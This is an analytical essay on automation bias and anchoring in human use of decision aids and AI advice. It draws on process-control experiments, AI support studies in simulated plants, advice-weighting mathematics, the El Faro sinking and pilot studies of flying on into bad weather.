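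They tested this in the second experiment, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had reported earlier. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Of 88 students, 11 accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
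- One had opened all of them and knew that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Reichenbach and colleagues write that in earlier experiments, up to half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed. The share was 11 of 18 in the first experiment described here and 5 of 11 in the second, but only about a fifth in an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. In that experiment, 74% of 23 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who did had checked only 49% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who did not.

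These results only partly fit Jovchevski and colleagues' two forms of automation bias. Students who never opened the contradicting readings showed the weak form, and the one who knowingly ignored them showed the strong form. The four who opened the readings without taking them in fall somewhere between the two. An investigator with only the log could easily mistake these four for people who had seen the evidence and dismissed it.

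### Could anchoring or confirmation bias explain the errors?

Some students may have failed to look because they anchored on the aid's diagnosis and stopped checking too soon, but saving effort explains this at least as well. In the first experiment, students opened about 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. For the most complicated faults, which also required them to try out some controls, they completed about 91% of the checks. Students with the most automated version of the aid mostly skipped trying out the controls, which was the most laborious part.

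Confirmation bias should produce a different pattern, with students opening readings that were likely to support the aid and avoiding those that might contradict it. The papers report how many necessary checks people skipped, but not whether they tended to skip the ones that could have proved the aid wrong.

Anchoring means giving new evidence too little weight, so it is a poor explanation for the students who looked at the evidence but don't seem to have registered it.

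Confirmation bias is harder to rule out. Manzey and colleagues consider it unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. That is a good argument against the idea that students thought about the readings and persuaded themselves of the wrong answer. But an expectation can also influence what someone sees at a glance. Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much too low, but it would have been normal if the aid had been right.

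Confirmation bias could have produced that mistake, but so could inattention followed by a guess. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis and can't remember a reading will naturally guess one that fits. Asking people to type in each reading before they accept a diagnosis would help. If they typed the correct reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, inattention would no longer be a good explanation.

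The student who knew about the contradiction might have been anchored, or might have trusted the aid more than his own reading of the gauges. That trust would have had some basis, since the aid was usually right and students working alone sometimes made mistakes. But he could have clicked on the readings again and found out in a few seconds whether he or the aid was wrong.

### What reduced the errors

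Having already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis was the most effective protection against accepting one. In the second experiment, half of the students saw this happen at the start. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. The difference is statistically significant but is based on only 11 errors.

After the early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then they continued to check more thoroughly. They opened 97% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure.

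A longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make people careless. The researchers had expected more errors after the longer run, but six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. However, the 20 correct diagnoses came within about two hours, while the GPS on the Royal Majesty had been reliable for three years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years in real workplaces.

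Missed alarms during training gave much narrower protection. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults for half the students. The other half saw no failures and were only warned that some might occur. When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When it missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, probably because the warned students had now experienced a missed alarm too.

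But experience of missed alarms did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. The 74% who accepted it came about equally from both groups, although by then everyone had encountered two missed alarms in the test itself. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

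This is partly sensible, because an aid that fails to notice some faults may still be good at identifying the ones it notices. But it means that operators need to practise with both kinds of failure. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the point about instructions, since the researchers had warned everyone to check. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic about training that includes a wrong diagnosis, because people made far fewer errors after it, at least on the same day.

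Giving the aid less to do did not clearly help either. The first experiment compared three versions:

- One only named the fault, and 6 of 14 students accepted its wrong diagnosis.
- One also listed what to do, and 7 of 14 accepted it.
- One also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them, and 5 of 14 accepted it.

The groups were so small that the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Manzey and colleagues also cite a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. In that study, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing, so the amount of automation may matter in some tasks.

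### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

More recent experiments use actual AI, but they haven't tested wrong diagnoses in the same way. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided the participants into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had a basic alarm system. The second had a system that prioritised important alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI.

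The AI detected faults early and displayed their likely consequences and the steps for recovery. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. One part, a model built from expert knowledge, estimated the probability of each possible fault and chose the action with the best expected outcome. It calculated this by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Another part, which had learned by trial and error in the simulation, suggested exact control settings.

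Each participant handled three emergencies. The first two involved falling pressure in a methanol tank. In both, participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster than the third group and had fewer alarms. In the third emergency, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI made little measurable difference there, except that participants who had it acknowledged more alarms. It did not significantly change the failure rate in any emergency.

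Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the third emergency:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and the AI | 31% | 45% |

The AI group comes third in one model and first in the other. Amazu and colleagues use the estimates that place it third to suggest that AI support works less well in very difficult situations. But because the order of the groups depends on the model, these estimates are not good evidence that the AI either helped or did harm.

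The experiment could not measure commission errors because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and judged participants partly by how closely they followed them. Someone who followed every suggestion without thinking would have scored perfectly on that measure. Participants who departed further from the AI's settings took longer to recover, but we would expect this if its advice was good. It doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed bad advice.

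Eye tracking gives some reason for concern, because participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures during critical alarms. They also reported a lower workload but scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what was going on. (The paper's abstract says that awareness increased, but its results show the opposite.) None of this shows that they would have accepted a wrong diagnosis. Looking at the AI's suggestions was a sensible use of time when the suggestions were right, and the Berlin experiments show that people can look at the other evidence and still miss an error.

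Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which 32 graduate students used an aid to choose the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. That is a substantial benefit, but an average may not show what happens when the aid chooses the wrong procedure. The aid in the first Berlin experiment also improved average performance, but it misled nearly half of its users on the one fault it got wrong.

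### Showing several possible diagnoses

Showing operators more than one diagnosis might prevent such errors. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, designed a display that lists possible faults with the AI's confidence in each. If it gives a blocked valve 55% and a failed pump 40%, an operator can see that the question is still open and look for a reading that distinguishes the two, such as the pressure between the pump and the valve.

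However, the display initially shows only the most likely diagnosis, in a yellow panel, and the operator has to select it to see the list of alternatives. An operator who is satisfied with the first diagnosis may never open the list. The operator can therefore still anchor on that diagnosis, which is one of the problems a list could help with.

The display also makes checking easier because the same screen shows which parts of the plant contributed to the diagnosis, whether any sensors seem faulty, and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the relevant abnormal operating procedure. That procedure is meant to deal with a problem before it becomes an emergency. The display could help operators who would otherwise skip a laborious check, but it might do less for people like the four Berlin students who opened every reading and took in too little.

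Cho and Lee have built the interface but have not yet tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situational awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. To find out whether the list prevents commission errors, they would also need cases in which the top diagnosis is wrong and the correct one is further down. Comparing the current design with one that shows the whole list immediately would help show whether the first diagnosis acts as an anchor.

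A list is also of little use if the correct answer isn't on it. Cho and Lee acknowledge that diagnostic AI can behave unpredictably in situations its training did not cover. At Halden, two steam generators were leaking, but most of the crews thought only one was. An aid that offered them a choice between a leak in generator 2 and a leak in generator 3 could have made that mistake more convincing.

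## Predicting students' grades with an AI: anchoring or sensible trust?

In most of the experiments so far, people who followed an aid's wrong answer could have anchored on it or simply trusted it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure anchoring on AI advice directly. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class.

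They started from an old explanation of anchoring, that people begin at the anchor and adjust away from it but stop too early because adjusting takes effort. If that is right, people with more time should move further from a wrong prediction.

### Ten seconds or twenty-five

In the first experiment, 47 workers saw ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours, absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, learning the correct answer each time, and then made predictions for 36 more with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, expecting the workers to know enough by then to spot the mistake. The time limit was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and changed after each block of nine students.

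Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other 28 predictions, 21 of which were right, only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit.

The effect of time is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Even if the effect were certain, it would be weak evidence of anchoring, because people judge a student better in 25 seconds than in 10 whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. The first experiment had no group of workers without the AI. If such a group had been right 48% and 67% of the time on the same students, the AI would have had no influence.

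The second experiment had 479 workers in five groups. The researchers trained a weaker AI on only seven of the ten facts workers saw. It was right about 60% of the time, about as often as workers on their own. Its high-confidence predictions were right 70% of the time, so its low-confidence ones must have been right only about half the time. Two groups got 25 seconds for the low-confidence predictions and 10 for the others, and one of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high".

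| Group | Correct when a low-confidence AI prediction was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

There were only two possible answers, so workers who were right when the AI was wrong had to give a different answer from the AI's. The AI clearly influenced people: when it made a wrong prediction with low confidence, workers with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time if they saw its answer and 61.8% if they didn't.

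But extra time alone had almost no effect. Workers with 25 seconds departed from these wrong predictions about as often as workers with 18, which casts doubt on the explanation of the first experiment. Showing the AI's confidence seems to have helped more, but every group that saw the confidence also got the altered times, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The altered times also had a drawback. Workers who got them without an explanation disagreed with 14% of the AI's correct high-confidence predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these workers came to distrust the AI because they got a long time only for the predictions it was least sure of.

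### Why following the AI may not be a bias

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling any of this anchoring bias. The researchers had told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, and had picked practice students so that the AI was right about 85% of them. But it was right on 66.5% of the first experiment's test data, and on only 58.3% of the predictions workers saw, which included the reversed ones. In the essay *The AI behind the curtain* (2026), Collins argues that researchers can't study anchoring bias after giving people good reasons to trust the anchor.

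Suppose a worker is 75% sure that a student will fail, and an independent AI predicts a pass. If the worker believes the false claim that the AI is right 85% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem they should think a pass is 65% likely and change their answer. If they knew that the AI was right only 58.3% of the time, they should think a pass is 32% likely and stick with "fail".

The mathematical model in *Deciding Fast and Slow* has the same difficulty. In simplified form, it is

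final odds = odds from the student's details × (p / (1 − p))^β

where the odds are those of the AI's answer being correct, p is how accurate the person thinks the AI is, and β is 1 for an unbiased person and more than 1 for an anchored one. For p = 0.85, the fraction is about 5.7. For p = 0.583, it is about 1.4, and β would have to be about 5 to have the same effect. An unbiased worker who believes the researchers will therefore behave exactly like a severely anchored worker who knows the truth. Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI, and that can't distinguish these two workers.

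Collins adds that researchers can't tell from a worker's disagreement with the AI whether the worker adjusted from its answer. A worker who starts from the AI's answer and reasons away from it would click on the same answers as one who defers to the AI unless something about the student looks obviously wrong.

The same influence helps people when the AI is right. To avoid ever being misled by its mistakes, they would have to ignore it. Collins points out that groups that followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer right ones, and the table fits this. Compared with workers who had 18 seconds, those who saw the AI's confidence got about 0.7 more answers right on the ten students for whom a low-confidence prediction was wrong. Across all 40 students, they gained only about 0.2, so they must have got about 0.5 fewer right on the other 30.

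I think these objections succeed against the claim that the experiments measured a bias.

Collins's broader claim, that people usually trust AI too little, needs more support. Collins cites an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That can also happen when people follow the AI often enough but in the wrong cases.

### How much weight an aid deserves

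As in the example of the ship's officer, an independent aid whose typical error is half yours deserves a weight of 0.8. To see why, suppose your error variance (the average squared error) is 16 and the aid's is 4. If you give the aid a weight of w, the error variance of your final estimate is

16(1 − w)² + 4w²

This is smallest when w = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8.

| Weight on the aid | Error variance |
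|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 |

A person who gives the aid a weight of 0.6 trusts it too little and does no better than someone who always copies its figure. But a researcher who looked only at the 0.6 could easily call it strong anchoring. The pathologists' weight of 0.44 and the pilots' acceptance of a route between two storms are ambiguous for the same reason.

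*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, varied the AI's recommendation and found that people adjusted their portfolios by only part of the difference between recommendations. This is a better measure of influence because it shows that the advice caused the change, but whether people adjusted too little still depends on how good the advice was.

Shared errors change the calculation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for merging predictions, gives a general formula for the best weights. For two estimates with the variances above, it reduces to

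w = (16 − c) / (20 − 2c)

where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the two errors move together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, c is 2 and the best weight on the aid rises to 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5, c is 4 and the best weight is 1, so your own estimate adds nothing useful. If you and the aid were equally accurate, the best weight would stay at 0.5, but averaging would remove less error.

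Operators don't know these correlations. Even forecasters with long records estimate them badly, and the review reports that ignoring them has often worked better than estimating them. The weight doesn't need to be precise, though. In the independent example, any weight on the aid between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as the aid alone.

### Numbers that carry no information

To show anchoring, researchers need to find that advice influences people more than the information in it justifies. The most direct way is to give people a number that contains no information.

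In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Across four experiments, people gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but still moved towards them. This is good evidence that numbers influence people partly for reasons unrelated to trust. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer. Kovach and colleagues describe another experiment in which people responded similarly to identical advice labelled as human or AI.

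Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a less relevant number in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*. In two experiments, they asked 390 people to estimate the market prices of used cars. For half of the cars, each person first saw an advertisement for garages with a price of 60,000 euros. When the cars had no asking prices, the advertisement raised the average estimate from 9,419 to 10,419 euros, a small and only just statistically significant effect. When the cars had asking prices, the advertisement had no detectable effect.

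The asking prices also raised estimates, but they contained real information, and people estimated more accurately with them than without. Haag and colleagues then added an AI that rated each asking price green for fair, yellow for moderate or red for unfair. They conclude that the AI reduced the harmful effect of anchoring, because the asking price influenced estimates less when it was rated red than when it was rated green.

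The result is less impressive when compared with having no AI. A green light brought estimates about 1,900 euros closer to the asking price. A red light moved them about 460 euros further away, but the standard error is about 830 euros, so the true effect could easily be zero. The AI clearly increased the influence of fair prices and may have slightly reduced the influence of unfair ones. This looks like sensible trust, because people should rely more on an asking price after learning that it is fair.

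Experiments with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, are harder to interpret. Researchers showed two groups of online workers the same 40 defendants, but lowered the scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for the other. The workers' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second.

The altered scores therefore had a large effect, and the workers did not correct for the errors, but they thought the scores were genuine. In a companion experiment, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and people without it about 54%, so moving a long way towards its score would normally be reasonable. The study with altered scores would have been a much better test of anchoring if workers had been told that a random draw had shifted them.

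### Does advice lower the standard of evidence?

Anchoring might also change how much evidence people want before they accept an answer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this on 290 people in the UK. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some had no AI, while others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation came by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The rest got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

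The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell real themes from false ones (sensitivity) from how readily they say yes (the criterion). With H as the share of real themes that someone accepts, F as the share of false ones, and Z as the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

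If half of the themes are real, a person who accepts 60% of real themes and 14% of false ones is right 73% of the time, and so is a person who accepts 86% of real themes and 40% of false ones. Both also have a sensitivity of about 1.33. Accuracy alone doesn't show that they tend to make opposite errors. The first person, with a criterion of 0.41, errs mostly by rejecting real themes, while the second, with a criterion of −0.41, errs mostly by accepting false ones.

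The groups in the experiment did not differ significantly in accuracy. But the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got only a recommendation than for people who had no AI, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. The criterion of the group without recommendations fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

Benk and Miller call the change a hidden bias, and a recommendation can indeed change the kind of mistakes people make. But people without AI used a very cautious criterion, about 1.16, where 0 favours neither answer. If real and false themes were equally common and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, recommendations moved people closer to the best criterion.

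A lower criterion is also not necessarily a sign of anchoring. People should need less evidence of their own to judge a theme present when a reasonably accurate aid marks it as present, and more when the aid marks it as absent. An aid that marks themes as present too often would therefore lower the average criterion even among people who used it sensibly. Separate criteria for the two recommendations would show whether people shifted further than the aid's accuracy justified. The recommendation-only group and the group without recommendations also differ by only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 for each group, so the advantage of leaving out the recommendation is uncertain.

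Another study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found a much larger change. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the 1% only to 7%, but it also made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. So without a reason to make the effort, some people had probably been accepting the advice with little thought. Inattention explains that at least as well as anchoring does.

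### Too much trust, or trust at the wrong times?

Guo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by distinguishing between following an AI too often and following it on the wrong occasions. Their measure shows how much each failing worsens decisions, whatever its psychological cause.

A person and an AI might disagree in 100 cases, with one of them right each time. If the AI is right in 80% of the 60 ordinary cases but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones, always following it gives 60 correct answers. Following it only in the ordinary cases gives 76, the best possible result for someone who knows only which type each case is. Good judgment about when to follow the AI therefore adds 16 correct answers.

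Now suppose the person follows the AI in 52 of the ordinary cases and 18 of the unusual ones, and can expect 64 correct answers. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but chose the best occasions, would follow it in all 60 ordinary cases and 10 unusual ones, and get 72. The person therefore falls 12 answers short of the best result:

- Four come from following the AI 70 times instead of 60. This is the reliance loss, 4/16 or 25%.
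- Eight come from choosing the wrong occasions. This is the discrimination loss, 8/16 or 50%.

Telling this person to trust the AI less would address only the smaller problem.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad.

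They also re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton that bears more directly on anchoring because it varied when people saw the AI's prediction. Online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction first, while others made their own prediction and then revised it after seeing the AI's. If seeing the AI's prediction first anchors people, the first group should rely on it less appropriately than the second.

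The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This gives some support to anchoring, and suggests that answering independently first helps people follow an AI about as often as they should, but doesn't help them recognise its mistakes. However, the measure depends on knowing what people would have answered alone, and the study didn't record this for those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. People who predicted first may also have anchored on their own answers instead of the AI's.

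## The sinking of El Faro and pilots who fly on: sunk costs under way

People on a voyage or flight sometimes keep to their original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. Researchers call this plan continuation. Like automation bias, the term describes a behaviour without giving its cause. The sunk-cost fallacy is one possible cause, because every mile uses time and fuel that turning back can't recover, and a captain may hate to waste them. But the captain may also have an outdated forecast, explain away bad news or worry about arriving late.

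On the evening of 29 September 2015 the US cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico. A day and a half later it sank in Hurricane Joaquin near the Bahamas, and all 33 people on board died. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017). Searchers recovered the ship's voyage recorder from 15,250 feet of water. It held about 26 hours of data and conversation from the bridge, so there is much better evidence of what these officers were thinking than there was for the Royal Majesty.

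### The voyage

The captain planned to take the usual direct route of about 1,100 nautical miles, east of the Bahamas. Joaquin was then a tropical storm about 600 miles from Jacksonville, and the captain expected it to stay north of the ship. The main alternative was Old Bahama Channel, which runs along the north coast of Cuba and would have added 160 miles, or about eight hours. He had gone that way a month earlier to avoid another storm. The NTSB considers his decision to leave port reasonable, because the ship could still have turned away through several passages between the islands.

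By the next morning the storm was a hurricane moving south-west towards the ship's route. The table lists the main points at which the captain received new information. The distances are estimates based on the ship's average speed of 19.3 knots up to noon on 30 September.

| Time | Miles covered | New information | Captain's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 6:24 am | 170 | The weather software showed the storm further south | Turned 7 degrees to the south |
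| 11:21 am | 260 | The captain of a sister ship reported a 100-knot gust near the storm | Kept his course |
| 2:14 pm | 320 | The Coast Guard broadcast a hurricane warning for the central Bahamas | Kept his course |
| 6:24 pm | 400 | A forecast predicted waves of up to 30 feet | Turned another 10 degrees to the south at about 7 pm |
| 11:13 pm | 490 | The third mate said they would pass 22 miles from the centre | Rejected a route to the south |
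| 1 October, 1:20 am | 530 | The second mate said they would meet the storm | Rejected a route to the south |

The captain turned south to try to pass below the storm, but the storm was moving the same way. "Every time we come further south the storm keeps trying to follow us," the second mate said.

By early morning the wind was tilting the ship, and seawater was pouring into a cargo hold through an open hatch. Cars broke loose and probably smashed a pipe, which let in more water. The tilt also cut off the engine's oil supply, and the ship lost propulsion at about 6 am. The recording ends at 7:39 am, ten minutes after the captain gave the order to abandon ship.

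### An outdated storm on the captain's screen

The officers had two main sources of weather information. The Bon Voyage System (BVS), a weather-routing program that was a decision aid but not AI, plotted the storm and its forecast track on a map. A satellite terminal on the bridge, known as Sat-C, printed the US National Hurricane Center's bulletins as text, and the officers had to plot the positions by hand. BVS used the same bulletins, but they were usually about six hours old by the time the supplier emailed them to the ship. The emails went only to the captain, who had to download each file and forward it to the bridge.

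Sometimes the delay was longer. On the morning of 30 September a fault made the supplier resend the previous file, so the captain and chief mate used a forecast more than 13 hours old to plan their first change of course. That night a new file became available at 11:04 pm, but the captain did not download it until 4:45 am, when its storm data were about 12 hours old. Two minutes later the Sat-C terminal received an up-to-date position for the storm.

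The captain then complained of "conflicting reports" about where the storm's centre was, and compared this to having five GPS receivers giving five positions. Both reports came from the same forecasters, but one was older. The NTSB thinks he most likely didn't realise that Sat-C was more current. It also found that the company had no effective training in BVS. The agency's short digest of the case, *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, notes that the supplier could have emailed more current storm data on request, but the captain never asked for them.

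The NTSB concludes that the captain had enough weather information but did not use the most current. Its statement of probable cause lists this failure, along with his insufficient action to avoid the hurricane and his late decision to muster the crew. The NTSB is more tentative about how the software affected his judgment, saying that he may have felt confident partly because the older data made the storm look less threatening.

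Up-to-date forecasts would not have solved the whole problem, because they were also poor. The forecast that the Hurricane Center issued at about 11 am on 30 September misplaced the storm's centre at 8 the next morning by 62 miles, and the one it issued 12 hours later misplaced it by 25 miles. The captain was planning to pass about 65 miles from the centre, so for most of the day his safety margin was about as large as the error in the best official forecast. He could not have known the size of that error, but he called the storm "very unpredictable", which was a reason to leave more room.

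### Could the miles already covered explain it?

The NTSB suggests several explanations for the captain's decisions: he expected the storm to turn north, he had grown used to risk, he wanted to keep to the schedule, and he had confirmation bias. It does not mention sunk costs. The remarks it quotes in its analysis are about the storm, the ship and the route, not about wasted miles or fuel. But people don't always say why they carry on, so we can still ask whether the miles already covered could have influenced each decision.

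Sunk costs can't explain the captain's original choice, because he texted an off-duty officer before the ship left the dock to say that he would take the direct route. They probably don't explain the small turn at 6:24 am either, when the ship had covered about 15% of the route. The chief mate called the other option "drastic" and said that a 40-knot wind didn't justify it. He was right if they were going to meet nothing stronger. The outdated forecast is the best explanation for this decision.

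It is less convincing for the decisions later that day. The captain of the sister ship wrote that the hurricane was getting stronger and moving south-west, and El Faro's captain replied that he had already altered his route and would be past the storm by 8 am. The NTSB says it would have been prudent to reconsider after the report of a 100-knot gust, which investigators could not verify. His response looks like confirmation bias, because he kept fitting bad news into the same plan. But he had survived a worse storm in the North Atlantic, with a gust of 102 knots, and may have believed the ship could cope even if the news was right.

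The miles already covered are most likely to have mattered in the early evening. At 6:24 pm the ship was about 60 miles from Northeast Providence Channel, which led to sheltered water. From there the captain could have continued west to the Florida coast, south to Old Bahama Channel and then east to Puerto Rico. This would have undone much of the day's progress. A captain could have refused because he couldn't bear to waste 400 miles, or simply because the detour ahead was long. He also had a reason to wait, because he seems to have thought that he could still divert later. At about 7 pm he told the chief mate that there were "lots of places to duck in to".

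Sunk costs are a poor explanation for the captain's last two refusals, even though the ship had covered almost half the route by then. The second mate was proposing to go south through Crooked Island Passage to Old Bahama Channel, which would have kept most of the ship's progress towards San Juan. But it would also have taken the ship through shallow areas at night, with little room to manoeuvre.

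The outdated forecast can't fully explain these refusals either. The captain had not downloaded the latest file, but the third mate gave him newer figures by phone. The third mate said afterwards that the captain seemed to think they would be south of the storm by then. That fits confirmation bias, but the evidence is incomplete because the recorder captured only the mates' side of the calls. The mates also made suggestions instead of insisting, and the second mate's call woke the captain from a sound sleep.

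Commercial pressure may have contributed throughout. Customers expected the southbound cargo on time, while the schedule for the return trip had some slack. The captain was also unsure whether the company would give him a job on one of its new ships. The NTSB found no direct evidence that the company pressured him, but says having a schedule could have been enough.

In an email that afternoon he asked the company whether he could take Old Bahama Channel on the way home, to avoid the uncertainty in Joaquin's track, so he was willing to add 160 miles when there was time to spare. But he expected the hurricane to be much stronger by then, which could also explain why he treated the two trips differently. If he gave too much weight to arriving late compared with the danger, that was a serious error but not the sunk-cost fallacy, because a late arrival is a future cost.

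### Pilots who meet bad weather early or late

Researchers have varied how far pilots fly in a simulator before the weather turns bad, to test whether the distance already covered affects their decision to fly on. None of the experiments described here included an AI adviser, so they are evidence about sunk costs in general, not about how people respond to advice.

The pilots in these experiments were flying under visual flight rules, which require them to stay clear of cloud and be able to see where they are going. Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, looked at more than 14,000 US accidents between 1990 and 1997 in general aviation, which includes most private flying. Only 2.5% involved pilots who flew into conditions too poor for visual flight, but 75% of those accidents were fatal, compared with 18% of the others.

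The best evidence for sunk costs comes from *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making* (2024), in which 36 licensed pilots each made two simulated flights, one along a coast in worsening weather and one across a mountain range as cloud spread beneath the aircraft. Pilots broke visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. Having flown further made them more likely to continue on the coastal flight, but the study does not report a similar effect over the mountains.

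This fits the sunk-cost account, but a longer flight can also influence a pilot in other ways, such as by causing tiredness or building confidence that the flight will go well. The study also found that pilots who continued were more tolerant of risk, and tended to be more active and better qualified.

Part of the reason for the experiment was that weather accidents tend to happen further into planned flights than other accidents do. That pattern is weak evidence of sunk costs, because a pilot who has been in the air longer also has an older forecast, and the weather has had more time to change.

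An earlier experiment found the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, had pilots fly a simulated cross-country route and meet bad weather either early or late. Those who met it early flew on for longer and further into it, although they had invested less in the flight.

In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Motivation and Investment*, Saxton (2008) found something similar when money was at stake. The participants were 40 pilots from a Florida aeronautical university, all with instrument ratings, which qualify pilots to fly in cloud. They had to fly a liver to a patient 42 minutes away under visual flight rules. The weather worsened after either 12 or 30 minutes, and a staged radio failure prevented the pilots from asking to switch to instrument flight rules. Everyone received 25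 dollars, and half could earn another 20 by reaching the destination.

Saxton expected the pilots with a bonus and late bad weather to fly on the longest, because they had the most to lose. They actually flew on for the shortest time:

| | Weather worsened after 12 minutes | Weather worsened after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for arriving | 12.8 minutes in bad weather | 7.0 minutes |
| No bonus | 7.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

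Neither the bonus nor the timing of the weather had a significant effect overall, but the bonus had one among pilots who met the weather early.

Saxton stopped counting at 15 minutes for everyone, because the pilots who met the weather late had only about that much flying time left. But each group had only ten pilots, and half an hour in a simulator is not much to lose.

Sunk costs may still sometimes influence pilots. Ronayne and colleagues found an effect with lottery tickets, where the choice was much simpler. But distance flown doesn't affect pilots consistently enough to assume that a pilot who flies on is thinking about the miles already covered.

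### Do pilots misjudge the weather?

The main rival explanation is that pilots fly on because they don't realise how bad the weather is. Wiegmann and Goh tested this with 32 pilots, most of them beginners and none with an instrument rating. About 45 minutes into a simulated one-hour flight, visibility fell from 5 miles to 2 and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500. Five minutes later, 22 were still flying towards the destination.

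The researchers then blanked the screen and asked what the weather had been like. Pilots who had continued overestimated the visibility by an average of 1.4 miles, while the estimates of those who had diverted were correct on average. The accuracy of these estimates was the best predictor of who continued. Pilots who continued also rated their skill more highly, although the two groups had similar flying experience. All the pilots had met the weather at the same point, so sunk costs can't explain why some continued and others didn't, unless the same investment mattered more to some of them.

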